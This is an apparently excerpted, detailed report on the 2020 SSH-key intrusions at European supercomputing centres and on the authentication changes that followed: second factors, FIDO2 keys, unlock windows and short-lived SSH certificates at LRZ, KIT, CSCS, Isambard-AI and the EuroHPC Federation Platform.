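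With an ordinary account, the attacker could read only that user's keys. LRZ's statement of 21 May, which Duo quotes, describes a second weakness: a software error that let somebody who had already logged in become an administrator. If one user in twenty (an invented figure) on a machine with 400 users had left an unprotected key to another centre, an attacker with administrator rights could collect 20 keys at once and try them all elsewhere.

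It is unclear which software flaw the intruders used. According to CDRinfo, the security company Cado thought it was one that was already public in 2019. James Davenport, who led the response at Bath, thinks it was probably a "zero-day", a flaw that had no fix at the time. Prompt updates could have confined the intruders to the accounts they had stolen if Cado is right, but would not have helped if Davenport is.

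The intruders may have had months to collect keys. Kranzlmüller dated the first known hacks to the beginning of 2020.

### Eleven days at Bath

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) is the most detailed account of the attacks. Davenport was the University of Bath's academic lead for supercomputing in 2020. Bath's supercomputer, Balena, had about 400 users, half of them students. The university had no plan for a security incident on Balena, and the machine's manager was on paternity leave.

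The warning reached Britain through Cray, the company that built ARCHER. Jülich told Cray's German branch, which told the British branch, which told ARCHER's operators. EPCC's own account, the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), agrees on the last step and explains that Cray and its parent company HPE had recognised traces that another site had warned them about. Jülich does not seem to have warned Edinburgh directly, although both centres had users to protect from the same intruders.

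News of the attacks reached the University of Bath at 23:23 on Monday 11 May, when a manager who was away forwarded an email with a vague subject line. He was on the mailing list only because Bath was involved in the Isambard supercomputer, and Davenport thinks universities not involved in Isambard were much worse off. Bath's staff started working on the problem at 13:36 the next day and asked Davenport to take charge.

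That afternoon they found an account through which the intruder could have reached Balena. At 18:04 the system administrator recommended blocking outgoing connections, and Davenport agreed three minutes later. The block mainly protected other centres from attacks through Balena. At that point the administrator had found no sign that anybody had taken control of the machine. By 14:40 on Wednesday he believed that somebody had compromised it, and at 15:27 he told users it was offline, 40 hours after the first email. Meanwhile, the team discovered that the university's mail system was treating the team's emails about the incident as spam.

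Then Davenport had to decide whose passwords to reset. People used the same password for Balena as for every other university service, including email and the online examination system. An intruder in control of Balena might have recorded passwords as people typed them, and the usual response would have been to make all 25,000 people at the university choose new ones. But the university was about to hold its first online examinations, on Monday 18 May, and the IT staff were away from campus because of the pandemic.

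On Friday morning he advised against a university-wide password reset. Only people who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May had to change their passwords. The service desk opened on Friday night and Saturday to help them, and the team sent a special message to students who had exams on Monday.

The reasoning was sound as long as Balena was the only place where the intruder could have recorded passwords and 3 May was early enough, but neither was certain. Bath had also told the academic sector's incident response team that the intruder had accessed its general Linux service, which the security manager believed was safe because its software was up to date. Davenport counts the decision among the things that went well, but also writes that the team should have been clearer about which users the attack might have affected.

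SSH keys got less attention than passwords, although a stolen key still works after a password reset. On Wednesday evening Isambard's staff suggested disabling all SSH keys because the attack had probably spread through them. Davenport noted that this would cause users a lot of trouble, and the message that Bath approved the next morning didn't mention keys. His timeline describes the password reset in detail but records no decision on the keys.

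On 20 May the team still didn't know how the intruder had gained administrator access. The company that had assembled the system had gone out of business, and an attempt to upgrade the operating system had run into problems with the storage. The team installed the available updates on the old version and reopened the system on 22 May, without a guarantee that they had fixed the vulnerability.

Davenport concludes that "the SSH ecosystem isn't fit for this hostile environment". SSH was suited to stopping attackers who listened to the network from outside, but in 2020 the attackers were already on the machines that people logged in to. Administrators can't check the passphrase on a user's private key or find out which computers the key is on. The criticism concerns how people store and use keys, not the protocol's cryptography. Nobody has suggested that the intruders broke the encryption or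 forged a signature.

### Was it about mining cryptocurrency?

On 15 May, the security team of EGI, a federation of European research data centres, published an advisory on two incidents. It attributed them to a "malicious group" that was breaking into academic centres "for CPU mining purposes", meaning to earn cryptocurrency with their processors. The attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials" (quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners*, 2020). In one case, the mining ran only at night, apparently to avoid detection.

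Headlines soon went well beyond the advisory by applying this explanation to all the closed supercomputers. WeLiveSecurity (2020) noted that EGI's team hadn't established that even its own two incidents were related. In a statement on 20 May, EGI (2020) reported mining software only "in some instances". The University of Edinburgh called reports that the ARCHER incident involved mining "incorrect". Kranzlmüller called mining an unproven hypothesis and added that LRZ would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption.

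Davenport and others suspected that the mining was camouflage, but he doesn't say for what. Espionage was the obvious candidate in May 2020, because American authorities had just warned of attacks on coronavirus research. Kranzlmüller also doubted this, because LRZ had no major coronavirus projects at the time of the first hacks, outsiders would have struggled to use the data, and the researchers were going to publish their results anyway. His argument is weaker for centres that held commercial or unpublished work.

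The night-time mining doesn't fit well with the idea that mining was a decoy, since a decoy works only if somebody finds it. But if the University of Edinburgh's statement is right, mining doesn't explain the attack on ARCHER. It also doesn't explain the months in which the intruders apparently moved between centres unnoticed. There may have been more than one group. According to Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers*, the security company ESET found a separate set of attacks that stole SSH credentials from supercomputers, and described the mining cases as "perhaps unrelated" to them.

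Investigators could settle much of this by comparing records from different centres. If the same stolen accounts and source addresses appeared at a mining site and on ARCHER, that would suggest one group attacked both. The dates would also help show the motive, which was probably money if an intruder started mining on the first night, but probably not if he read files for three months and started mining in May.

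The most direct evidence would be a record of which files the intruders opened and how much data left the machines. LRZ said on 21 May that it had found no sign of anyone reading or changing ordinary users' data. Kranzlmüller was confident that his staff would notice a large transfer, but they might have missed someone copying a few small files, or a large one slowly. Missing records prove little, because intruders can tamper with logs. Bath received a warning on 13 May that an intruder had probably done so at another British site. At Bath, Davenport reported "no evidence (either way)" on whether anyone had taken anything.

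The centres have published very little that answers these questions. Bavarian police and prosecutors investigated the LRZ case with five of the centre's staff, and CSCS (2020) was still looking for the cause when it announced its reopening on 27 May. EPCC promised an analysis of the root causes but didn't name them in its quarterly report. Davenport says that, as of June 2026, people without access to classified information still don't know what the hack was.

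### What the repairs cut

Centres had to reopen without knowing who the intruders were, but they could still block the route the intruders had used. Different centres blocked it at different points.

| Repair | Where | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting all registered keys | ARCHER, LRZ, Dresden, CINECA | Logins with keys already stolen | Theft of the new keys |
| Resetting passwords | ARCHER, LRZ, Dresden, CINECA, Bath | Logins with recorded passwords | Stolen keys, unless staff also deleted them |
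| Requiring a passphrase | ARCHER, LRZ, Dresden | Immediate use of a copied key | Keys whose owners ignored the rule |
| Key plus password | ARCHER | Logins with a stolen key alone | Theft of both |
| Blocking SSH to other centres | Dresden | Direct jumps from its machines to other centres | Logins from a user's own computer |
| Restoring and updating systems | ARCHER, Bath | Back doors and known flaws | Flaws nobody had identified |

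Deleting keys was the most urgent repair because stolen keys would otherwise have kept working. The Helmholtz centre in Dresden-Rossendorf removed every user's keys from the affected systems at noon on 15 May, and also removed them from its code-hosting site (HZDR's *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys* (2020)). In Flanders, users who did not upload a new key by 27 May would lose access until they did, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020). On ARCHER, resets increased self-service requests from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

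EPCC restored ARCHER's local file systems to their state before the break-in, scanned the other file systems, and changed administrators' credentials as well as users'. New user keys alone would not have been safe, because an intruder who still had administrator rights could have added their own key to the new list.

Centres disagreed about whether to trust keys or passwords in the meantime. Göttingen's computing centre switched off password logins on 15 May and kept keys (GWDG, *Information*, 2020). KIT instead blocked SSH keys when its machines reopened in mid-June (KIT, 2020), which broke the automated work of many research groups until it introduced a second factor that summer. Göttingen's choice protected against recorded passwords, and KIT's against copied keys. KIT's rule fitted the attack better, since keys were the known way it spread. But Göttingen had found no trace of the intruders,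 and it asked users to remove any key whose private half had ever been on a machine other than their own, which dealt with the same risk if they complied.

From 21 May, ARCHER required both an SSH key with a passphrase and a new ARCHER password. It again relied on users' honesty for the passphrase, but it checked the password itself, so an intruder who found an unprotected key on another machine could no longer get in with the key alone. The rule protected users less if they connected from another supercomputer, because an intruder who controlled that machine could copy their key from it and record their ARCHER password as they typed it.

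Dresden's repair dealt with that case by blocking most connections to and from other centres. Its machines accepted SSH only from the campus network or through a VPN, and users could no longer use SSH to connect from them to anywhere off campus. Staff also moved away the private keys that users had stored there. Researchers could still transfer data through dedicated machines, but they could no longer connect directly from one supercomputer to another, which was why they had stored keys there.

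LRZ planned to reopen only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so that its staff could watch who was logging in.

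## How have second factors been added since 2020?

Centres reissued keys and passwords after the 2020 attacks, but a thief could steal the new ones as easily as the old. Several German and Swiss centres now also require a second factor. *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (RWTH Aachen, 2023) and *Two-factor authentication (2FA)* (MPCDF, the Max Planck Society's computing centre) both give the attacks as a reason.

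Not everyone drew that conclusion at first. *Security in an evolving European HPC Ecosystem* (Pleiter, Varrette and colleagues, 2021), a report for PRACE, advised centres to switch off password logins, accept keys and require a "from" clause. It presented second factors as one benefit of keeping users' identities in a central register.

### One-time passwords

To set up one-time passwords, the user normally scans a QR code with a phone app. The QR code contains a seed, a secret that the centre's server also keeps. After that, the phone and the server can compute the same codes without contacting each other:

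code = T(HMAC(seed, ⌊*t* / 30⌋)) mod 10<sup>6</sup>

Here *t* is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, so the number in the inner brackets goes up by one every 30 seconds. HMAC mixes that number with the seed in a way that nobody can practically reverse. T turns part of the result into a whole number, and its last six digits are the code.

There are a million possible codes. NIST, the American standards institute, allows at most 100 wrong attempts in a row before a service must disable the app or device. A thief who has the password would therefore have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a code before reaching the limit.

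The server's copy of the seed must be kept secret, unlike a public key, because anyone who steals it can generate the user's codes. KIT therefore keeps the seeds on a separate server from the rest of its identity system. MPCDF encrypts its seeds and programs its own hardware tokens, so that the manufacturer never has them.

The user's copy needs protecting too. NHR@KIT's *Login* warns users not to install the app on the computer they log in from, because malware there could collect both the password and the code. LRZ requires a separate device, though it presumably can't check where users have installed the app.

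The main weakness is phishing. A fake login page can collect the user's password and code and pass both to the real page within seconds. NIST does not consider any code that a user types to be phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to a particular connection. LRZ also offers push messages, which the user accepts on her phone, but she could accept a login that a thief started.

### FIDO2 hardware keys

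FIDO2 is a standard for devices that sign logins with a private key they never reveal. The device is often a small USB stick such as a YubiKey. To use one with SSH, the user plugs it in and runs `ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk`. This creates two files that look like an ordinary key pair, but the "private" file is useless without the device. At each login, the device signs only after she touches it. Discoverer, a supercomputing centre in Bulgaria, explains that malware on her laptop can copy the file but not the private key.

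A fake login node can't pass the signature on either. Each SSH signature is valid for only one connection (Ylonen and Lonvick, *SSH Authentication Protocol*, 2006), and the fake node has separate connections to the user and to the real login node. FIDO2 keys therefore resist relaying as well as copying. Ordinary SSH keys also resist relaying, but a thief can copy them. A one-time password expires so quickly that copying it is nearly useless, but a thief can relay it.

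A YubiKey doesn't always provide this protection. At MPCDF, it can only be used to generate one-time passwords, and LRZ's setup seems to work similarly, since the user touches the key when the terminal prompts for a code. A fake login node could relay that code like any other.

FIDO2 logins also have security gaps. bwHPC's *SSH with FIDO2 Security Keys* tells users to skip the passphrase, and bwHPC logins require only a touch of the key. Someone who stole an unlocked laptop with the key plugged in could log in as its owner. KIT, however, recommends a passphrase in addition to the touch.

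A user who loses her hardware key can still log in to bwHPC's machines with a password and code. A phisher can therefore ask her for those even while she still has the key. She is fully protected from phishing only if the centre lets her turn the other methods off.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. As of May 2026, bwHPC lists one second-factor device at about €18. Discoverer advises users to register two devices and keep the spare in a separate place. Its guide doesn't cover Windows, where Discoverer considers the necessary software unreliable.

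### A code at every login

LRZ has required a second factor for all logins to its Linux Cluster since 11 July 2023, according to its *Two-Factor Authentication on the Linux Cluster*. LRZ's *Two-Factor Authentication on SuperMUC-NG* gives the same date for the centre's larger machine. A notice covering both machines, *Linux Cluster Höchstleistungsrechner* (2023), gives 18 September 2023, so LRZ may have introduced the rule in stages. LRZ's *Access and Login to the Linux-Cluster* also describes the second factor as mandatory.

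LRZ users log in with a password or key and then enter a code. LRZ still discourages keys, but a thief can no longer get in with a stolen key alone. Two of bwHPC's machines, BinAC 2 and JUSTUS 2, also require a code as well as a key. Users there manage their own `authorized_keys` files, so an intruder in an account could add a key. The intruder would still need a code to log in with it later.

Typing a code for every connection is tedious for people who connect dozens of times a day. MPCDF, which requires a code for all SSH access, suggests using OpenSSH's ControlMaster feature. The user enters her password and code in the morning, and later logins and file transfers share that first connection. MPCDF restarts its gateway machines every week, which ends any connections still open.

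CSCS in Switzerland checks the second factor earlier, before users log in over SSH. According to CSCS's *Multi Factor Authentication*, users must first register a phone or similar device for one-time passwords and create "certified SSH keys", which are SSH certificates. Anyone who tries an ordinary key gets the error "Permission denied".

Centres also have to let users back in when they lose a phone. At CSCS, a user enters her username and password, receives a link by email and registers a new device. Anyone with her password and access to her email could do the same. MPCDF is stricter. If the user has no backup method and can't send a suitably signed email, her account's contact person has to confirm the reset.

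### A code once a day

KIT developed a different approach in 2020, after its ban on SSH keys had disrupted automated work. Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues, in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, describe how they built it in six weeks. It works as follows:

1. The user connects with her key, and the login node asks a central server which of her keys are currently valid.
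2. If she hasn't entered a code in the past hour, the server leaves her keys off the list and the login node refuses them.
3. The login node then asks for a one-time password, followed by her ordinary password for the service.
4. If both are correct, the server adds all her keys for interactive use to the list for an hour.

KIT still uses a one-hour window, according to NHR@KIT's *SSH Keys*. bwHPC's *SSH Key Authentication for HPC Clusters* lists longer windows of 8 hours for one machine and 12 hours for two others. Aachen has required a second factor since 15 January 2024 and asks key users for it once every 10 hours, according to RWTH Aachen's *MFA*.

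Ruhr University Bochum uses a browser for the second login step on its Elysium machine. After the login node accepts the user's key, it shows her a web link. She logs in there with her university account and second factor, gets a four-digit code and types it into the terminal. For the next 14 hours she can log in with only her key, but only to the same login node and from the same IP address.

| Machine | When users enter a code | Ordinary key expires after | When a copied key works alone |
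|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Cluster and SuperMUC-NG (LRZ) | Every login | Unclear | Never |
| BinAC 2 and JUSTUS 2 (bwHPC) | Every login | Unclear | Never |
| HoreKa 2 (KIT) | Once per 1-hour window | Six months | During the window, from permitted networks |
| bwUniCluster 3.0 (bwHPC) | Once per 8-hour window | 180 days | During the window |
| Helix and NEMO 2 (bwHPC) | Once per 12-hour window | 180 days | During the window |
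| CLAIX (Aachen) | Once per 10-hour window | 12 months | During the window |
| Elysium (Bochum) | Once per 14 hours, login node and address | Unclear | During the window, on that node and from that address |
| Lichtenberg (Darmstadt) | Password logins only | Unclear | Any time |

FIDO2 keys don't need a window, because a thief can't copy them. NEMO 2 introduced them on 1 December 2025, and they work there as soon as the user registers them (NEMO, 2025). bwUniCluster 3.0 also accepts them, but Helix does not. Users can keep them for 720 days on both NEMO 2 and bwUniCluster 3.0, four times as long as ordinary keys.

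### How much of the year does a stolen key work?

Suppose a researcher uses bwUniCluster 3.0 on 220 days a year and enters one code each morning. Her ordinary key is then usable for

220 × 8 = 1,760 hours out of 8,760, or about 20% of the year.

With a 12-hour window, the figure is 30%. At KIT it would be 2.5% if she entered one code a day, though she might need several. Without a second factor, a copied key would work all year.

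These percentages are the chance that a thief gets in if he tries once, at a random time. A program that tried the key every half hour would probably succeed on her next working day, unless staff noticed the failed attempts. The login node checks a key only when a connection starts, so the thief may also be able to stay connected after the window closes. One hour could be enough, since the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would take 23 minutes to download at 100 megabytes a second.

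Key expiry limits how long an attacker can keep trying. If a key lasts 180 days and he steals it at a random point in that time, it has 90 days left on average. At Aachen, where keys last 12 months, the average would be six months. RWTH Aachen's *Manage SSH keys* requires a new pair after expiry, as do KIT and bwHPC, so users can't register the old key again. Expiry also disables forgotten keys.

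Forgotten keys are a risk under KIT's design because when a user enters a code, the server unlocks all of her interactive keys, including any on an old laptop she no longer uses. If a thief has copied one of those keys, she also unlocks his copy each time she enters a code to start work.

The window at KIT also doesn't seem to depend on the user's network address. Buchmüller and colleagues describe a server that looks up which keys are valid for a user, with no check that the key login comes from the same place as the code. bwHPC and Aachen don't mention such a check either. KIT does limit logins to a list of mainly academic networks, and people elsewhere usually have to connect through their institution's VPN. This would stop a thief who connects from a rented server. It would do less against an intruder on another university's computer, which is how the 2020 attacks spread.

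Bochum's window is the longest, but a copied key is probably less useful there because the thief would have to connect from the user's own address, for example by controlling her laptop or another device behind the same router. MPCDF's shared connections also protect her from someone who has only copied her key, because the connection exists only on her laptop. Both designs let her enter a code about once a day without making her key usable everywhere.

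### Keys that escaped the rules

TU Darmstadt planned to require a second factor for password logins to its Lichtenberg cluster from 8 December 2025. Its *2FA at Lichtenberg HPC* (2025) says that logins with SSH keys "are not affected", which fits the university's view that keys are safer than passwords.

That view depends on users setting passphrases, and even those may not be enough, since Buchmüller and colleagues found hints that the 2020 attackers had tried to crack some. Darmstadt's rule protects against stolen passwords, but an attacker who repeated the 2020 attacks using keys without passphrases would not need a code.

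Freiburg had a strict rule on second factors, but the software didn't fully enforce it. NEMO (2023) announced that all login nodes would require a second factor from November 2023. The team delayed the start by a week to fix a problem, with new dates of 13 November for one login node and 27 November for the other. Later, on NEMO 2, ordinary keys were supposed to work for only 12 hours after the user entered a code, and to expire after 180 days.

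Until the team noticed in January 2026, the login nodes mistakenly accepted keys from users' own `authorized_keys` files. Neither limit applied to these keys, because they never passed through the central server, which therefore couldn't lock or expire them. Presumably, anyone with such a key could log in at any time without a code. The NEMO team didn't report how long the error had lasted or whether anybody had misused it. A centre could catch this mistake by adding a test key to a local `authorized_keys` file after each settings change and checking that the login node refuses it.

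### Programs that can't enter a code

Many research groups have programs that submit jobs or copy results overnight, when nobody is there to read a code or touch a device. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) raises this problem for two particle-physics experiments at CERN. Second factors suit researchers who submit jobs by hand, but the experiments' teams want jobs to be submitted automatically after the initial setup. LRZ also warned its users that automatic data transfers might stop working.

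A group could store the seed on its server and let the program calculate the codes. But then anyone who broke into the server would find the seed next to the key, and the second factor would add very little protection.

*2FA + SSH* (Lingenhöl, 2023), a talk about KIT's system, presents the temporary unlocking window as a way to keep automated workflows running. The window helps with a script that a researcher starts at her desk, but not with one that runs overnight, when nobody is there to enter a second factor.

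For unattended programs, KIT and bwHPC offer "command keys", which work at any time without a code. An administrator has to approve each key, and it can run only one command, from a specified address or small network. At KIT, command keys expire after a month. Aachen also requires a fixed command and an administrator's approval, but its instructions don't mention an address restriction.

An address restriction stops a thief who copies the key to his own computer, but not one who controls the group's server. Buchmüller and colleagues report that the 2020 attackers had compromised some of the servers that sent jobs to supercomputers automatically. An intruder on such a server could still run the command the key permits. In bwHPC's example, that command gives read-only access to one directory, so the intruder couldn't change files but could copy any model weights stored there. A key used only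 to upload training data could have write-only access instead.

At some American centres, particle-physics experiments submit all their jobs through a dedicated gateway server, and the supercomputer accepts the server's SSH key only from the server's own IP addresses. The *Blueprint* counts the address as a second authentication factor, which is generous, because an intruder on the server would have both the key and the right address. LRZ offers Globus, a separate service for moving data, and prefers it to copying files over SSH, but doesn't present it as a solution for automated work.

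The simplest approach is to exempt some users or accounts from the second factor. In 2023, NEMO invited users who needed SSH without a second factor to contact its support team. CINECA initially applied its new rule only to personal accounts, according to its *REMINDER*. Discoverer tells people with automated jobs to use an ordinary key instead of a hardware key.

| Arrangement | Thief copies the key to his own computer | Intruder controls the group's server |
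|---|---|---|
| Command key with a fixed address | Can't log in | Can run the one permitted command |
| Ordinary key, accepted only from the gateway's address | Can't log in | Can do anything the account allows |
| Exemption with no other limits | Can do anything the account allows | Can do anything the account allows |

Command keys preserve the most protection but take more work, because someone has to specify the exact command, wait for approval and, at KIT, register a new key every month. A group whose work changes often might reasonably prefer a gateway. An unrestricted exemption is hard to justify for an account that can read valuable weights, because it allows login with only a key, which is often stored on an unattended server.

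### Adoption and measured effects

There appears to be no survey of how many European supercomputing centres require a second factor. The nearest figures come from a 2023 survey of American universities and other institutions, in which 40% required a second factor for every application that used their logins, up from 5% in 2020 (Lewis 2024, *More MFA Mandated in Higher Ed*). That survey covered university services in general, so it doesn't measure how many supercomputers let users in with a key alone.

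Nor does anyone seem to have measured whether second factors reduced break-ins at these centres. There is a measurement for Microsoft's commercial accounts, in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023). Attackers compromised an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of those with one, a reduction of

1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%.

The difference is very large, but some of it may arise because people who turn on a second factor are also more careful in other ways. The result also doesn't apply directly to supercomputers. A Microsoft account has no SSH key that a thief can copy and use during an 8-hour window, and Darmstadt users who log in with a key never enter a code. LRZ's rule is closest to what the study measured, because it requires a second factor at every login.

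Centres also have to consider how much more they can ask of users. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) found that only 10% of study participants managed to set up an SSH key and log in with it, although all had a technical background. Most needed outside help and still made critical security mistakes. The paper also tested an alternative based on passkeys, the FIDO2 credentials that many websites now accept, and found that this design would have prevented 47% of the errors people made with SSH keys.

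## How do short-lived SSH certificates work, and who uses them?

An SSH certificate lets a centre check a user's identity about once a day without leaving a long-lived key behind. The user signs in on a website, and a certificate authority then signs her public key together with her username and an expiry time. At the centres below, certificates last between 8 and 24 hours. British, Italian, Swiss, Finnish and Belgian centres already use these certificates for logins, and the EuroHPC Federation Platform has offered them across several machines since April 2026.

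### How the authority signs a key

The details differ between centres, but a typical login works like this:

1. A program on the user's laptop makes a key pair, or takes one she already has, and sends the public key to the authority.
2. The program opens a web page, where she signs in with her university login or the centre's own.
3. The authority finds out which projects she belongs to.
4. If she has a current project, the authority creates a certificate with her public key, her username, and a start and end time. It signs the certificate with its own private key.
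5. She connects to the login node. Her laptop sends the certificate and signs the connection with her private key, as in an ordinary key login.
6. The login node checks the authority's signature, the expiry time and the username. It then checks her signature against the public key in the certificate.

The login node never stores the user's key. It needs only the certificate authority's public key, which an administrator copies to the machine and names in one line of the SSH settings (Favaro-Bedford, 2025, *Conch-quering Federated Cloud SSH!*). A machine with 7,000 users can then store one key instead of 7,000 or more, though each user still needs a local account.

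CINECA's *Access to the Systems* includes a sample certificate from 12 May 2025. It contains a serial number, the user's email address and one permitted username. It is valid for eight hours, from 11:55 to 19:55, although the same guide gives the validity period as 12 hours. The certificate also lists what the user may do in the session, such as opening a terminal and forwarding ports. Agent forwarding isn't on the list, so the login node should refuse it, even though the guide's instructions for Windows users include switching it on in their SSH program.

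The sample has an empty field for restrictions. An authority can use this field to limit a certificate to certain internet addresses, much like Jülich's "from" clause.

### How certificates compare with registered keys

| | Registered key | SSH certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | User uploads a public key or adds it to her own file | Authority signs a public key after a web login |
| What login nodes need | Every user's public keys | The authority's public key |
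| Expiry | Often none; 180 days at some German centres | Hours |
| Blocking one credential | Delete the key from every list | Wait for expiry, or tell the login nodes to refuse the certificate |
| User leaves her university | Key works until somebody removes it or her account | She can't renew after the university closes her login |

The Aalborg researcher who changed jobs could keep using LUMI with a key she had registered a year earlier. A 12-hour certificate would have expired by the next day, and she could not have started a new session with it. WAYF's *SSH access for web-based federated logins* presents this as one of the main advantages of certificates, but only if the login nodes accept nothing else. Otherwise an intruder could add an ordinary key during one session and never need a certificate again.

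Certificates may also discourage credential sharing. DeiC (2023) argues that project leaders are far less likely to hand out their university login than a private key. That seems plausible, since the university login usually also gives access to their email.

Revocation is harder with certificates, because the login node has no list of users' keys to delete from. CSCS in Switzerland lets users revoke a certificate by its serial number, and its *Using SSH* says this takes effect immediately on all CSCS systems. A centre that can't revoke certificates has to block the account or wait for the certificate to expire.

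### How long a stolen certificate lasts

A registered key that lasts 180 days has 90 days left on average when a thief copies it, compared with 6 hours for a 12-hour certificate.

A thief can use a stolen key for 360 times as long as a stolen short-lived certificate. The files he copies may also not include a valid certificate. For example, a thief who finds the user's files on a lost laptop a week later can't use them to log in.

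A user who gets one 12-hour certificate each working day has a valid certificate for about 30% of the year. An SSH key at bwHPC that is unlocked for 12 hours each working day is usable for the same share of the year. But a copied bwHPC key works again the next time the user enters a code, while a thief whose stolen certificate has expired has to steal a new one.

Six hours is still plenty of time to steal a model. The download in the earlier example took 23 minutes. The chance that a 12-hour certificate has at least that long left at a random moment is

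1 − 23 / 720 ≈ 97%.

Even the other 3% may not save the weights, because a download that has already begun can carry on after the certificate expires.

### The EuroHPC Federation Platform

Researchers who won time on several EuroHPC machines used to register separately at each one, according to Lanzanova (2026). The EuroHPC Federation Platform, first released on 15 April 2026, lets them register once and manage their projects in one place. CSC leads the group that develops it.

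Users sign in through MyAccessID, which then gets them a certificate from an authority run by Denmark's DeiC. DeiC wrote the software with WAYF. WAYF reports that NORDUnet, the Nordic research network, is working with DeiC to provide the platform's copy of the software.

EuroHPC JU announced access to "multiple operational" machines but didn't list them. They include LUMI, and guides from other centres describe using the platform on Vega in Slovenia, on Arrhenius in Sweden and at IT4Innovations in the Czech Republic. In December 2025, LUMI's *EuroHPC Federation Platform* predicted that the first release would cover most EuroHPC machines then in production. It is unclear whether MareNostrum 5 or JUPITER has joined, and Discoverer's documentation still describes only logins with keys registered in advance.

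The platform started with new projects and allocations, so older login methods continue beside it:

- LUMI uses certificates for projects managed through the platform and registered keys for all others, according to LUMI.
- On Arrhenius, EuroHPC users get certificates from the platform's authority, while other users log in with a password and a verification code. NAISS's *How to login using the terminal* describes both.
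- Vega has its own two-factor login as well. IZUM's *Login information* says that for now only people with a chip passport can use the platform, although chip ID cards should work later.

A LUMI user with one project of each kind therefore needs both a certificate and a registered key. If the two projects share a username, someone who stole her registered key could presumably read both projects' files without a certificate.

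The platform's certificates are "short-lived", but neither WAYF nor GÉANT's *EuroHPC Federation Platform webinar series (Feb–May 2026)* (2026) gives their lifetime in hours. The lifetime can't be inferred from the software either, because the operator can choose a different one for each certificate authority.

### Does the platform require a second factor?

Developers have differed on whether login requires multi-factor authentication (MFA). *EuroHPC Federation Platform* (Nortamo, 2025), written soon after work on the platform began, describes a login "with optional MFA". GÉANT's design for MyAccessID certificates requires two factors, because the centres regard command-line access as an advanced method.

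In the latest account, from December 2025, Öster lists a second factor as "enforced on all interactions", including requests for SSH credentials. If the university doesn't check a second factor, the platform does.

Öster's answer is newer than Nortamo's and agrees with GÉANT's design, so the platform most likely requires a second factor whenever a user requests a certificate, but not for each SSH connection. However, Öster described the platform four months before its release, and the launch announcement doesn't mention second factors.

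### Isambard-AI, step by step

Isambard-AI is a British national supercomputer for AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs it and requires certificates for SSH. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which the team completed in less than six months.

The login uses four programs. Clifton runs on the user's laptop, and Conch is the certificate authority. Keycloak handles web logins, and Waldur keeps the list of projects and members. MyAccessID UK's *Federated IAM Using Keycloak and MyAccessID* gives the example of a user called `cwoods`, who belongs to the project `brics` on Isambard-AI and the project `demo` on Isambard 3, a smaller machine.

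He types `clifton auth`, and his browser opens Keycloak's login page. He chooses the university login and signs in through MyAccessID. Keycloak then uses his email address to look up his projects in Waldur, and rejects the login if he has none. He approves a prompt, Conch signs his public key, and Clifton saves the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 hours, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. Clifton can also write his SSH settings, so a short command such as `ssh brics.aip2.isambard` connects him to the right machine and project.

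The lookup depends on universities sending the right email address. MyAccessID UK treats the addresses as verified, but a university that sent the wrong one could give a user access to another person's projects. LUMI found a similar mistake when one university sent duplicate identifiers.

Each user has a separate Linux account for every project. If `cwoods` runs a malicious package in `demo`, the package can't use his permissions to read the files in `brics`. On LUMI, one account can belong to several projects, so the same package could read the files in all of them. The separation helps less if a thief steals his certificate, because the certificate lists his accounts for all his projects.

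Connections pass through an access server, which runs from a read-only disk image and has almost no other software. People outside the Isambard team can use a "kill switch" there to disconnect one user immediately or to shut out everyone. This handles revocation well because it also ends open sessions. The security company NCC Group monitors Isambard's logs day and night.

Administrators have separate accounts and a separate network, and must use hardware keys. Alam and colleagues expected there to be about 20 administrators, none with full rights over every service. Alam and colleagues also describe ordinary users' access as multi-factor, but a researcher's second factor at the web login seems to depend on her university.

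Some users have no MyAccessID login. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sign in with their employer's own system. BriCS creates accounts by hand for people from smaller organisations. They have no university login that closes when they change jobs, so somebody has to remember to remove their BriCS accounts.

### What happens when the login service fails?

The MyAccessID outage of May 2025 didn't affect key logins to LUMI. On Isambard, university users who had requested a certificate just before the same outage began could have worked until evening, but those who started later in the day couldn't have logged in at all.

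MyAccessID UK recognises this problem and suggests emailing login codes as an alternative. AIRRPortal, the website where researchers apply for time on Isambard-AI, already does this. MyAccessID UK considers a code emailed to a university address about as strong as a university login. That is reasonable if the mailbox has the same protection as the login, but a thief who finds the mailbox already open on a laptop wouldn't need to log in.

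BriCS also bans users from using programs such as `tmux` to keep a session running on a login node after they disconnect, because this gets round the 12-hour limit. The ban covers any attempt to bypass the certificates, "including by AI agents". An idle session ends after 24 hours, so one that began just before the certificate expired could outlast it by a day or more.

### Leonardo, Alps and ECMWF

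Leonardo users request a certificate with a free program called `step`. It opens CINECA's login page, where they enter a password and a one-time password. By default, the certificate is available only through the key agent and disappears when the computer restarts, so a thief who copies the disk shouldn't find a usable credential. Users can also save the key and certificate as files, and the program then asks for a passphrase.

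Austria's MUSICA supercomputer uses the same program with its own certificate authority, so a researcher who uses both MUSICA and Leonardo has to log in to each authority separately. ASC, which runs MUSICA, explains how to keep the settings for the two systems apart.

CSCS requires signed keys on Alps, its main system, and checks a second factor before signing. Certificates last one day by default, but users can ask for a one-minute certificate, which is long enough to start a file transfer. They can request up to five certificates a day. Users then connect through an access server called Ela. CSCS used to generate key pairs itself and send users the private key. It still offers this option but plans to remove it. In 2026, CSCS retired the older service for managing keys.

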